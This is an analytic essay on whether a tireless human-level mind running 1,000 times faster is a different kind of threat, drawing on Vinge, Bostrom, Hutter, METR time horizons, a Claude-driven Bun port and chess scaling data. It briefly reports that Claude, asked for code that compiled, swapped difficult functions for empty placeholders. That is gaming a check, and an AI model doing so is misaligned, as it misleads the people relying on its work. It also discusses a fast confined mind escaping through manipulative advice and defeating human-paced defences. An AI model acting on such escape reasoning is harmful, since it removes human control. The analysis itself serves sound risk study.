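# Is a Faster, Tireless Human-Level Mind a Greater Threat Than a Human? What Speed Alone Buys a Planner

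## What it means to run a human mind a thousand times faster

The fast human-level mind is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. It supposes a mind that reasons only as well as a capable human but thinks 1,000 times faster and never tires. This multiple, called the speed-up factor, is an assumption, and it is well below estimates that machines could think 10,000 times faster than humans.

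The experiment raises two questions. The first is whether such a mind is a different kind of threat from a human, or the same kind with more time to work. The second is whether it could make a guaranteed plan, meaning one that succeeds whatever the world and its opponents do. Human plans are at best likely to succeed, but someone with centuries to prepare might seem able to remove the remaining doubt by working through everything that could go wrong.

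In an early version of this idea, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers of *The Coming Technological Singularity* to imagine being confined to their own house, with a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within some years of their own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Five years for the prisoner would be about two and a half minutes for the captors.

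In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. Milan (2024) quotes the passage at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times biological speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds, writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and watches a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet over several hours. Several hours is somewhat too long for a fall of one metre, which takes about 0.45 seconds. That fall would seem to last 75 minutes at 10,000 times biological speed and seven and a half minutes at 1,000 times. Seven and a half minutes is ample time to decide how to catch the cup, but the arm catching it would still have less than half a second to reach it.

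### Speed, copies and quality of thought

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) gives the definitions of three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far outstrips that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The mind in the thought experiment is stipulated to have only the advantage of speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that an AI whose hardware limited it to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

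Serial speed is how fast a mind can advance one chain of thought in which each step depends on the last. Copies are instances of the same mind working at once, and they add labour without speeding up any single chain. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Copies also need a task that can be split into parts, and they lose some effort to communicating with one another. A fast mind can do the work of many copies by taking their tasks in turn, but copies cannot match the fast mind on a problem whose steps must be done in order.

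The guide considers one exception, that a group may bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. Copies of a single mind gain little from this, since they all start with the same knowledge. They have a different advantage, described in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), an essay that shares its title with the later book. Each new copy begins work with everything its predecessors had learned, while a new human has to grow up and go to school.

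Quality of thought is what a mind can work out given unlimited time. In the same essay, Bostrom suggests that qualitative advantages, though harder to predict, may matter more than processing power. Speed and quality are not completely separate, because Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind might spend subjective centuries designing a better mind, for example. That better mind would fall outside this thought experiment, which covers only what a mind can do while its quality of thought stays human.

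### The fast-running dog

Vinge did not think speed was the important part. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) uses the dog to argue against a technological singularity, a point at which machines improve their own intelligence at a runaway pace. He says a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence rests on many years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not shorten, and that some problems grow harder faster than any computer improves. If each further step of a search doubles the work, for example, a thousandfold speed-up allows only about ten more steps in the same time.

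All this seems right about dogs, but it proves less about humans. The dog fails at chess because it lacks some ability that chess needs, whereas a fast human-level mind already has the abilities that people use to write software, run companies and deceive one another. The argument does establish that such a mind will not work out anything entirely beyond human thought. Nobody knows where that limit lies, since no person has ever had a thousand years to think about one thing.

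Another comparison in Vinge's essay suggests, by contrast, that a speed-up this large could amount to a difference in kind. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, he writes, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected still faster simulation to bring a change as radical as the one that separates humans from other animals. But humans gained their speed over natural selection by acquiring a new ability, foresight, so the comparison cannot show what a thousandfold speed-up would do without any new ability.

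In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Hutter treats a mind as an agent that exchanges observations and actions with an environment. If both speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same, and without an outside clock the speedup has no effect. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions become better reasoned. But it also receives less information per unit of its own time, so by its own clock its decisions become less informed. People outside would appear slower to the agent "(but not dumber)".

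In Vinge's example of a fast-thinking prisoner, a reply that takes a captor ten seconds lasts almost four months on the prisoner's clock. The prisoner can weigh every word and draft a thousand answers, but gets no more replies per calendar day than an ordinary prisoner would. Hutter thinks there may be a limit to how much an agent can do with limited information, though he grants that this is much less clear than the limit on how much information a slow agent can digest. Vinge is confident that the prisoner would escape, but he doesn't address this problem. Years of reflection would improve the prisoner's advice, but whether the captors act on it depends on facts about them that the prisoner may not be able to learn by reflection.

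Hutter also warns against separating speed from intelligence too sharply. Many algorithms give better answers the longer they run. Anyone dealing with a fast mind under a shared deadline will therefore see better decisions, and may be unable to tell whether speed or cleverness produced them.

### The arithmetic of subjective time

Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind does, measured by how long a human would take to do it. It equals clock time multiplied by the speedup, but the results are hard to remember without a table.

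| Outside time | Subjective time at 1,000 times | Subjective time at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | 19,000 years |

The right-hand column supports a claim by the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. In his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris imagined a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He reasoned that because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, the machine should think a million times faster and do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. A million weeks is about 19,200 years, so his figure is roughly correct. He also said that a six-month lead over a competitor would amount to 500,000 years, which is correct at the same speed.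 At 1,000 times human speed, the same lead would amount to 500 years.

Harris's arithmetic is sounder than his premises. He infers the speed of thought directly from the speed of components, which does not follow without an account of how many component steps a thought takes. He then asks how anyone could constrain a mind "making this sort of progress". This treats 20,000 years of thinking as 20,000 years of progress, even though only one week would pass in the outside world, limiting the new information the mind could receive.

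Tirelessness is an advantage separate from speed. A person in full-time work puts in about 2,000 hours a year. A mind that needs no sleep, weekends or holidays can work all 8,760, about 4.4 times as many. With a speed-up of 1,000 as well, it can do about 4,400 human working years in each calendar year. Employers can already get the same 4.4-fold increase in hours by hiring people in shifts, but they have to hand the work over several times a day.

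However, "never tires" has to mean more than shifts can provide. Vinge expected his fast-thinking prisoner to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the essay, he wrote that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". At 1,000 times human speed, those few thousand years pass in a few calendar years. The thought experiment therefore assumes much more than freedom from sleep, because the mind must stay fresh for thousands of years.

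### Waiting time

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism" on his blog The Technium. He argues that no intelligence could find out how the human body works by reading all the existing scientific literature and thinking about it, because the answer isn't there and someone has to run the experiments. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another guide in the reading-group series, his objection is that progress will soon have to wait for slower processes, however fast the thinking is.

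A simple formula shows how much this matters for a given plan. Waiting time is the part of a plan spent on events that faster thinking does not shorten, such as experiments, deliveries and other people's decisions. Then:

duration = waiting time + thinking time / speed-up factor

Suppose a project takes a human 100 days, 30 spent thinking and 70 spent waiting. A mind ten times faster finishes it in 73 days, and a mind 1,000 times faster finishes it in 70 days and 43 minutes. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up, and because the 70 days of waiting remain, no speed-up makes the project even one and a half times as fast. If the project instead involves 99 days of thinking and one of waiting, a mind 1,000 times faster finishes it about 91 times as fast as a human. How dangerous or useful a fast mind is therefore depends heavily on how much of its project is spent waiting.

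The formula treats waiting time as fixed, which may understate the fast mind's advantage. A planner can sometimes reduce the waiting by thinking more, for instance by finding a design that needs fewer trials or by working out how to run trials side by side. Suppose the planner in the 100-day project spent 10,000 days of thought, about 27 years, looking for a route with only 40 days of waiting. At 1,000 times human speed the search would take ten days, and if it succeeded the whole project would take 50. No human team would spend 27 years on that search. More thinking helps only if the project allows a shorter route.

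### What would count as a guarantee, or as a different kind of threat

Guaranteed plans exist in some simple games. Hutter observes that noughts and crosses has an optimal strategy, which no intelligence can improve on. A child who has learned it will never lose, however fast the opponent thinks. This guarantee is possible because the game has few positions, fixed rules and nothing hidden. Outside such games, a planner has to predict what will happen, and every thinker is limited in how far ahead it can predict. More thinking time raises the odds of success by letting a planner prepare for many more contingencies, but success is guaranteed only if the planner has prepared for all of them.

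Almost everyone would agree that a fast hostile mind is a greater threat than a slow one. People disagree about whether the threat is different in kind, and three tests make that claim specific enough to check.

A mind passes the staffing test if it achieves something that no human organisation could achieve with more time or more staff. This is hard, because one mind at 1,000 times human speed does the yearly work of about 4,400 people, and many companies and every large army employ more than that. The mind is most likely to pass on a long chain of dependent steps with a deadline, since the organisation then has no extra time and extra staff cannot shorten the chain.

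The pace test is whether the mind can defeat defences that rely on human pace. At a thousand times human speed, an intruder has the equivalent of a week to think if an alarm brings a guard within ten minutes, and 19 years between the meetings of a weekly committee. Organisations tend to be slower still than their members, as *Superintelligence 5* illustrates with a theft of chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react as fast as any individual, but any intelligence the company adds must have gone into its procedures months or years earlier. Defences planned in advance may hold against a fast mind where improvised ones would not.

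The offset test is whether more defenders could make up for the planner's speed. If an extra thousand analysts would restore the balance, the threat is larger than a human one but of the same kind. Extra defenders help when they can divide the work. But when they have to answer one rapid sequence of moves, each depending on the last, a thousand people react no faster than one, and the defenders would need fast machines of their own.

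## How fast machines could think, and how fast they work now

The best-known argument for a speed-up of more than 1,000 times comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate that present hardware could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain does. The AI systems of 2026 are far slower than that, and much of their speed comes from running many copies at once.

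### The 10,000-times estimate

The calculation compares neurons with transistors, the switches that make up a computer chip. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons send only about 100 pulses, or spikes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a machine needs 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of one spike:

1,000,000,000 switches per second / 1,000 switches per spike = 1,000,000 spikes per second

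1,000,000 spikes per second / 100 spikes per second = 10,000 times human speed

Only the longest chain of dependent steps limits the speed, so the figure of 1,000 transistor operations counts just those that run one after another. Many people object that a neuron is far too complicated to imitate with 1,000 operations, and they may be right about the total. But operations that run side by side take more hardware and power, not more time.

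Yudkowsky and Soares explain this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book. They acknowledge that their 1,000 steps cover the spike itself, with its varying strength, but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how much circuitry that computation takes, though they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 steps in series. The speed-up is ten million divided by the number of steps, so another 1,000 steps would halve it to 5,000. A total of 10,000 steps would reduce it to the 1,000 used in the thought experiment, and 100,000 would reduce it to 100.

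A deeper objection is that a spike may be the wrong unit. Nobody has built a machine that thinks by reproducing a brain's spikes, and we can infer little from the speed of an imitation neuron about a machine that works differently. The supplement partly allows for this by presenting the figure as a bound on what is physically possible, not as a forecast.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. At the same energy per thought, a mind 10,000 times faster would draw 200 kilowatts, and real chips would need more. A common estimate of the brain's computation is 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, and one leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15, so the fast mind would need between 1,000 and 10,000 chips working on a single train of thought. A large data centre has that many, but they may not be able to exchange results quickly enough, because moving data between chips often takes longer than the arithmetic.

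Heat is a much stronger objection to a higher estimate. Some writers leave out the allowance of 1,000 steps and suggest that digital minds might run ten million times faster than people. Even at the brain's efficiency, one such mind would draw 200 megawatts. One critic of that estimate pointed out that the best image-recognition models, which are much smaller than a mind would be, already struggle to process 60 frames a second. He thought 100 times human speed plausible, at perhaps 100 times the energy, and added that the argument for danger mostly holds at that speed. His objection is weaker against the estimate of 10,000 times human speed, which already includes the allowance.

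The thousandfold speed-up in the thought experiment therefore falls between a cautious guess and a hardware calculation, neither of which is a measurement of a thinking system.

### Output speed in 2026

People can measure how fast language models write. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and does much of its reasoning by generating text before it answers. The page *Claude Fable 5.1* from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists that Anthropic model at 62 tokens per second. The company's page on *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026 at its highest reasoning setting, gives 71. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts Claude Opus 5 at about 53, with a fast mode that runs at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed.

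Less capable models can be much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which ranks 87 models using Artificial Analysis data from June, puts Mercury 2 first at 1,075 tokens per second. Mercury 2, developed by Inception, reaches this speed by drafting many tokens at once and refining them together.

For comparison, people speak English at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. A token averages about three quarters of a word.

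| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech | Multiple of human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 19 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 71 | 21 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 40 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 67 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 107 | 67 |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 320 | 200 |

Speaking speed is a poor measure of thinking speed. Some forecasters estimate that people think at around ten tokens a second, which would make GPT-6 Astra only seven times faster than a person.

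These rates depend partly on hardware. A provider can serve the same model faster by using chips designed for the purpose or by devoting more hardware to each user, but this costs more. Anthropic offers a fast mode for the newer *Claude Fable 5.2* at up to 2.5 times the normal speed and twice the price per token.

The measurements also show that component speed is a poor guide to the speed of thought, and inferring one from the other was the weak step in Harris's argument. At 71 tokens a second, each token takes about 14 milliseconds. In that time a transistor could switch 14 million times, while a fast neuron would fire once or twice. Each token takes so long because the model has to fetch billions of stored numbers from memory and do an enormous calculation with them. It usually cannot start the next token until it has finished.

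### From tokens to finished tasks

A model that writes 20 times faster than a person speaks does not finish its work 20 times sooner, partly because it may write far more. In a comparison by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra produced text at nearly the same rate at its two highest settings (45 and 47 tokens per second), but it took about 19 minutes per task at the highest and about nine at the next one down. The extra ten minutes of reasoning raised its score on the company's intelligence index from 55 to 57.

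Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, are also slowed by waiting for those tools, such as for a page to load or a test to finish. Even a model that supposedly thinks at many times human speed can take a long time to complete a task. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models operate ordinary computer programs, OpenAI estimated by simulation that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, about 75.

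The most useful figure for whole tasks, though rough, comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are "typically several times faster" than human experts on software tasks they complete successfully. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Faster typing also contributes. The human experts were new to each task, so the agents' lead over someone who already knew the work would be smaller.

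"Several times" is far less than 1,000. It also excludes the tasks the agents failed, where their speed was of little use.

### Eleven days of porting

A much larger gain appears when many agents work together. Until 2026, Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted mostly of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate that code in 11 days into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, so he is not a neutral source. But the translated code is public, and it passed Bun's existing test suite of more than a million checks on all six platforms.

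Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and had it write down the rules. He then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 files. After that, he ran about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days, up to four at a time, each with 16 copies of Claude. Typically one copy wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which makes the port roughly 33 times faster in calendar time. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, and 11 days contain 264 hours, so the system did the work of about 23 engineers working around the clock. Sumner had up to 64 copies running, which is more than enough to explain the result even if each copy worked no faster than a person.

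Serial speed did contribute, most visibly in the translation stage. At their peak, the 64 copies together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, an average of 20 each, counting those that were only reviewing. No programmer could translate a line every three seconds for hours. At the combined peak rate, the whole program would have taken less than seven hours, but the port took 11 days, so most of the time went on something other than writing at full speed.

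In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely reports that the translation took about two days, repairing about 16,000 compiler errors took about 12 hours, and getting the tests to pass took about five days. These stages had to happen in order. Within each stage, the copies could divide the work by file, but they still had to wait for programs to compile and tests to run. Sumner had also forgotten to raise the disk speed of the rented machine, so a single slow search could freeze everything for minutes.

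The token count gives a similar result. The port used 690 million output tokens, or about 726 a second over the 11 days. If each copy wrote at Fable 5.1's speed of 62 tokens per second, an average of only about 12 copies were writing at once. The others were reading, waiting, or not running at all.

The port fails the staffing test, since three people could have done the same work in a year. Even so, it marks a remarkable change in what one engineer can attempt. Sumner says he would never have done it without the AI. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices.

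Speed also multiplied some mistakes. Within two minutes of the first full run, the copies were overwriting one another's work because each used version-control commands that affected them all. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. Each time, Sumner corrected the instructions and restarted the process. The finished version introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired, and fixed 128 old ones. Gergely thinks such a port needs an engineer who knows the program very well and an extremely thorough set of tests, and many projects have neither.

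### Whether the machines tire

In one sense, the machines don't tire. The copies repaired compiler errors from midnight until 11.30 in the morning while Sumner and his colleagues slept, and nothing suggests that a copy works worse as the hours pass. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

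But a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. GPT-6 Astra's holds a million tokens. Writing without pause at 71 tokens a second, the model would fill it in about four hours, and sooner if it also had to read. To go on, it must then discard or summarise what came before, and it can lose information each time. The copies in the Bun port got round this by working on small pieces with shared written rules, while a human watched their output for most of the 11 days.

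The AI systems of 2026 never need sleep, but the thought experiment assumes much more than that. Researchers have directly measured whether these systems can also keep a long piece of work on course.

### RE-Bench, an early race against the clock

METR ran one of the first careful comparisons in 2024. Its RE-Bench experiment used seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, such as making code run as fast as possible or training a better small model. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and METR gave the same problems to agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, the leading models of the time. METR scored each attempt by how far it improved on a starting solution.

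With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans narrowly overtook them, and with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were split across several attempts and only the best one counted, so this last comparison partly measured how much repeated attempts help.

The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. That gave them a strong start, but they made poorer use of additional time. The experiment is an early example of a much faster mind losing to slower ones because the contest went on longer.

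Those models are now old, and the eight-hour crossing point is out of date. METR has since included RE-Bench in a larger set of tasks, on which 2026 models succeed at work that takes people considerably longer than a workday.

### How long a task can be

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve showing how the agent's predicted chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half.

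A horizon of 12 hours means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human expert 12 hours. The agent itself may finish in a fraction of that time.

METR estimates that the horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that it was at least 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks to measure anything higher. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time nearer to four months.

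The exact values are uncertain. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

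### Why success falls as tasks lengthen

The simplest explanation is that errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If its 50% horizon is 12 hours, it completes a 24-hour task a quarter of the time and a 120-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. It has a 99% chance of completing a task that is about ten minutes long. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

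METR's findings fit this picture fairly well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and adaptability to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The simple arithmetic no longer applies when an agent notices and repairs an error, because that error doesn't make the whole task fail.

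But bad luck is only part of the explanation. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks were apparently beyond it, and longer tasks are more likely to include at least one step it can't do.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 agents in OpenAI's own research completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. By contrast, METR's benchmark would have suggested an even chance of success on tasks of 12 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters have badly overestimated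 what agents can do in practice. He is right about the level of ability, but the OpenAI figures are harder to use against the trend, since researchers may have handed over different kinds of work as the models improved.

The weakness is greatest where success depends on judgement. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

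Copies can make up for some of this unreliability. If each attempt at a task has a 35% chance of success and the attempts fail independently, four copies have an 82% chance of at least one success. Copies don't help with tasks the model always fails, and someone still has to recognise the successful attempt. Bun's test suite could do that immediately for every file. If a plan's result appears only after an irreversible step, there is no such test, so the planner has to choose among the copies' proposals before knowing which would have worked.

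## Chess: what more thinking time is worth

A chess player can test a move before making it by working through the possible replies. The rules never change, both sides see the whole board, and nobody disputes the result. If extra thinking time helps anywhere, it should help in chess, and people have been measuring how much it helps since the 1970s.

### How Elo ratings work

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess uses. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, then:

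expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400))

With a lead of 200 rating points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(-0.5)), or about 0.76 points per game. That is about 76 points in 100 games, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The expected score rises to 91% with a lead of 400 points and 99% with a lead of 800. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, an international master is typically rated around 2,400 and a grandmaster 2,500 or more. Only a few dozen players exceed 2,700.

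### Ten doublings

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson had his chess machine Belle play 20-game matches against itself, with one side looking one move further ahead. The version that looked three moves ahead scored four points out of 20 against the version that looked four ahead. The rule of thumb at the time was that each doubling of speed added 100 Elo points, though Thompson found smaller gains at ratings above about 2,000.

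Later tests also show the gain shrinking. *Useful data*, from the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program (or engine), describes their modern version of Thompson's experiment. Looking eight moves ahead instead of seven gained 191 points, but looking 18 ahead instead of 17 gained only 52. In *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, fastgm reports a test in which the engine Komodo 9.3 played 3,000 games against itself at each of eight successive doublings of thinking time, from about 0.2 seconds a move to about 50. The first doubling was worth 144 points and the eighth 51.

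A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings. What it is worth depends on how much time the player had to begin with.

| Engine and starting point | Gain from ten doublings | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s rule of thumb, 100 points per doubling | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| Komodo 9.3, from 0.2 seconds a move | about 820 | 99% |
| Komodo 5, from 50 seconds a move | about 280 | 84% |
| Komodo 9.3, from 50 seconds a move | under 80 | 61% |

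The last two rows are extrapolations. For Komodo 5, a forum member called Kai proposed in *Elo points gain from doubling time* that each doubling of thinking time adds 107 × t^(-0.2) Elo points, where t is seconds per move. Another member fitted a curve to the Komodo 9.3 results that levels off completely. The two curves differ widely at long thinking times, so the exact scores are not very reliable. On both curves, though, a thousandfold speed-up is nearly decisive for a player who has a fifth of a second per move, and helps much less if the player already has a minute. Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, puts the gain from a doubling at almost nothing for today's best engines.

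### Draws and guarantees

Some of the shrinkage comes from draws. One programmer argued in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that a good enough player may be able to draw against any opponent, however strong. Nearly every game between top engines of similar strength now ends in a draw if the opening is balanced, according to the Stockfish project, so testers often start from openings that favour one side. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14, which is three years older, by 164 Elo points from lopsided openings but by only 72 from ordinary ones. The engine with more time may be finding better moves that no longer change the result.

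Even a planner with unlimited time to think seems unable to guarantee a win from an even position against a defender who already plays well enough. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it.

Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left, and an engine can look up the answers in tables. Access to the tables for endings with up to six pieces once gained Stockfish about 16 points. The developers could not measure any gain for Stockfish 17.1, presumably because it already plays those endings so well without the tables.

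### Why an engine's own copy is a convenient opponent

These figures come mostly from engines playing themselves, which probably exaggerates the value of time. Two copies of an engine evaluate positions the same way, so the one with more time finds nearly everything the other finds and then searches deeper. A differently built opponent may be strong in exactly the positions the engine evaluates wrongly, and more time may then only let the engine search deeper with the same faulty evaluation.

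Another difficulty is that the Elo system assumes players can be ranked in a single order of strength, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by more. Komodo's total gain of 766 points over eight doublings relies on this assumption, because it is the sum of the gains from eight matches between neighbouring time limits. The slowest and fastest versions did not play each other.

Self-play does allow a useful comparison between serial speed and copies. In an older Stockfish test, eight processor threads searching together scored 179 points better than one, while a single thread given eight times as long scored 218 points better. Extra threads were almost as good as extra time. Chess suits parallel search unusually well, since threads can examine different lines of play at the same time. They also share their findings through a common memory, which is much closer cooperation than separate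 minds could manage by exchanging messages.

### Can a weaker player catch a stronger one?

Human players gain a great deal from more thinking time. Good evidence comes from their games against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose developers have made versions that give "odds", meaning they start with a piece missing. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, compares two groups of people who played Leela when it started without a rook.

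The first group were grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2,714. They played blitz, mostly with three minutes each for the whole game plus two seconds a move, and scored 25% in 59 games. The second group, in Jerusalem, had an average rating of 2,166. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and scored 29% in 31 games.

So players rated nearly 550 points lower did slightly better when they had about 25 times as long to think. Kaufman estimates that the longer games add about 600 points, while the usual estimate is 500. Since 25 times as long is fewer than five doublings, each doubling adds between 110 and 130 points. The true figure may be lower, because 12 of the 17 Jerusalem players were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

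This is good evidence that speed can make up for a large difference in ability. A mind with the skill of an ordinary master, thinking 25 times faster than a person, should be able to compete with the world's best players at blitz. A thousandfold speed-up is more than five doublings beyond that, and we can't tell from these games how much a human would gain from the extra time.

A speed advantage helps a weaker player less when the stronger player also has plenty of time. Stockfish 14 needed roughly six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in games of about ten seconds a side, and 16 times as long in games of about a minute. A thousandfold speed-up would easily cover either, but the speed-up needed rose as the games grew longer. If it kept rising, even the largest realistic speed-up could be too small to match a better player with enough time.

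### Hex: trading training for time

A player can improve by learning more before the game or by thinking longer during it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns a game by playing itself. A search looks ahead using the network's suggested moves and its evaluations of positions. By varying the size of the search after training, Jones measured how much thinking a less trained network needed to match a better trained one. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much computing in training could replace about 15 times as much during play. At that rate, a hundred times as much computing in training would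 replace about 225 times as much during play.

Jones had expected thinking time to take much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a player has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise. In Hex, a fast player can work out during the game what a better player has already learned, which supports Hutter's warning about separating speed from intelligence.

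The exchange has limits, however. Jones tested searches of one to 512 positions, and each network's results levelled off as the search grew. Hex also suits the method because the search can follow every move exactly. In medicine, a person can't replace training by thinking longer in front of the patient.

The computing needed to train a perfect player rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. A thousandfold increase in computing would therefore be enough for a board only three or four rows and columns larger. This is the kind of steep growth Walsh had in mind.

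Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. The same result would follow if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. In this very simple model, a player with a thousand times its opponent's compute would still lose one game in 1,001 on average. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern isn't confined to Hex.

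### Starting a piece down

Just as extra time can make up for weaker play, better play can make up for a worse starting position. In one month early in 2024, a version of the chess engine Leela that starts without one of its knights scored 92% in more than 1,100 games against opponents with an average rating of 2,389, according to the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler. The games ranged from bullet, with a minute or two per player, to rapid, with ten minutes or more.

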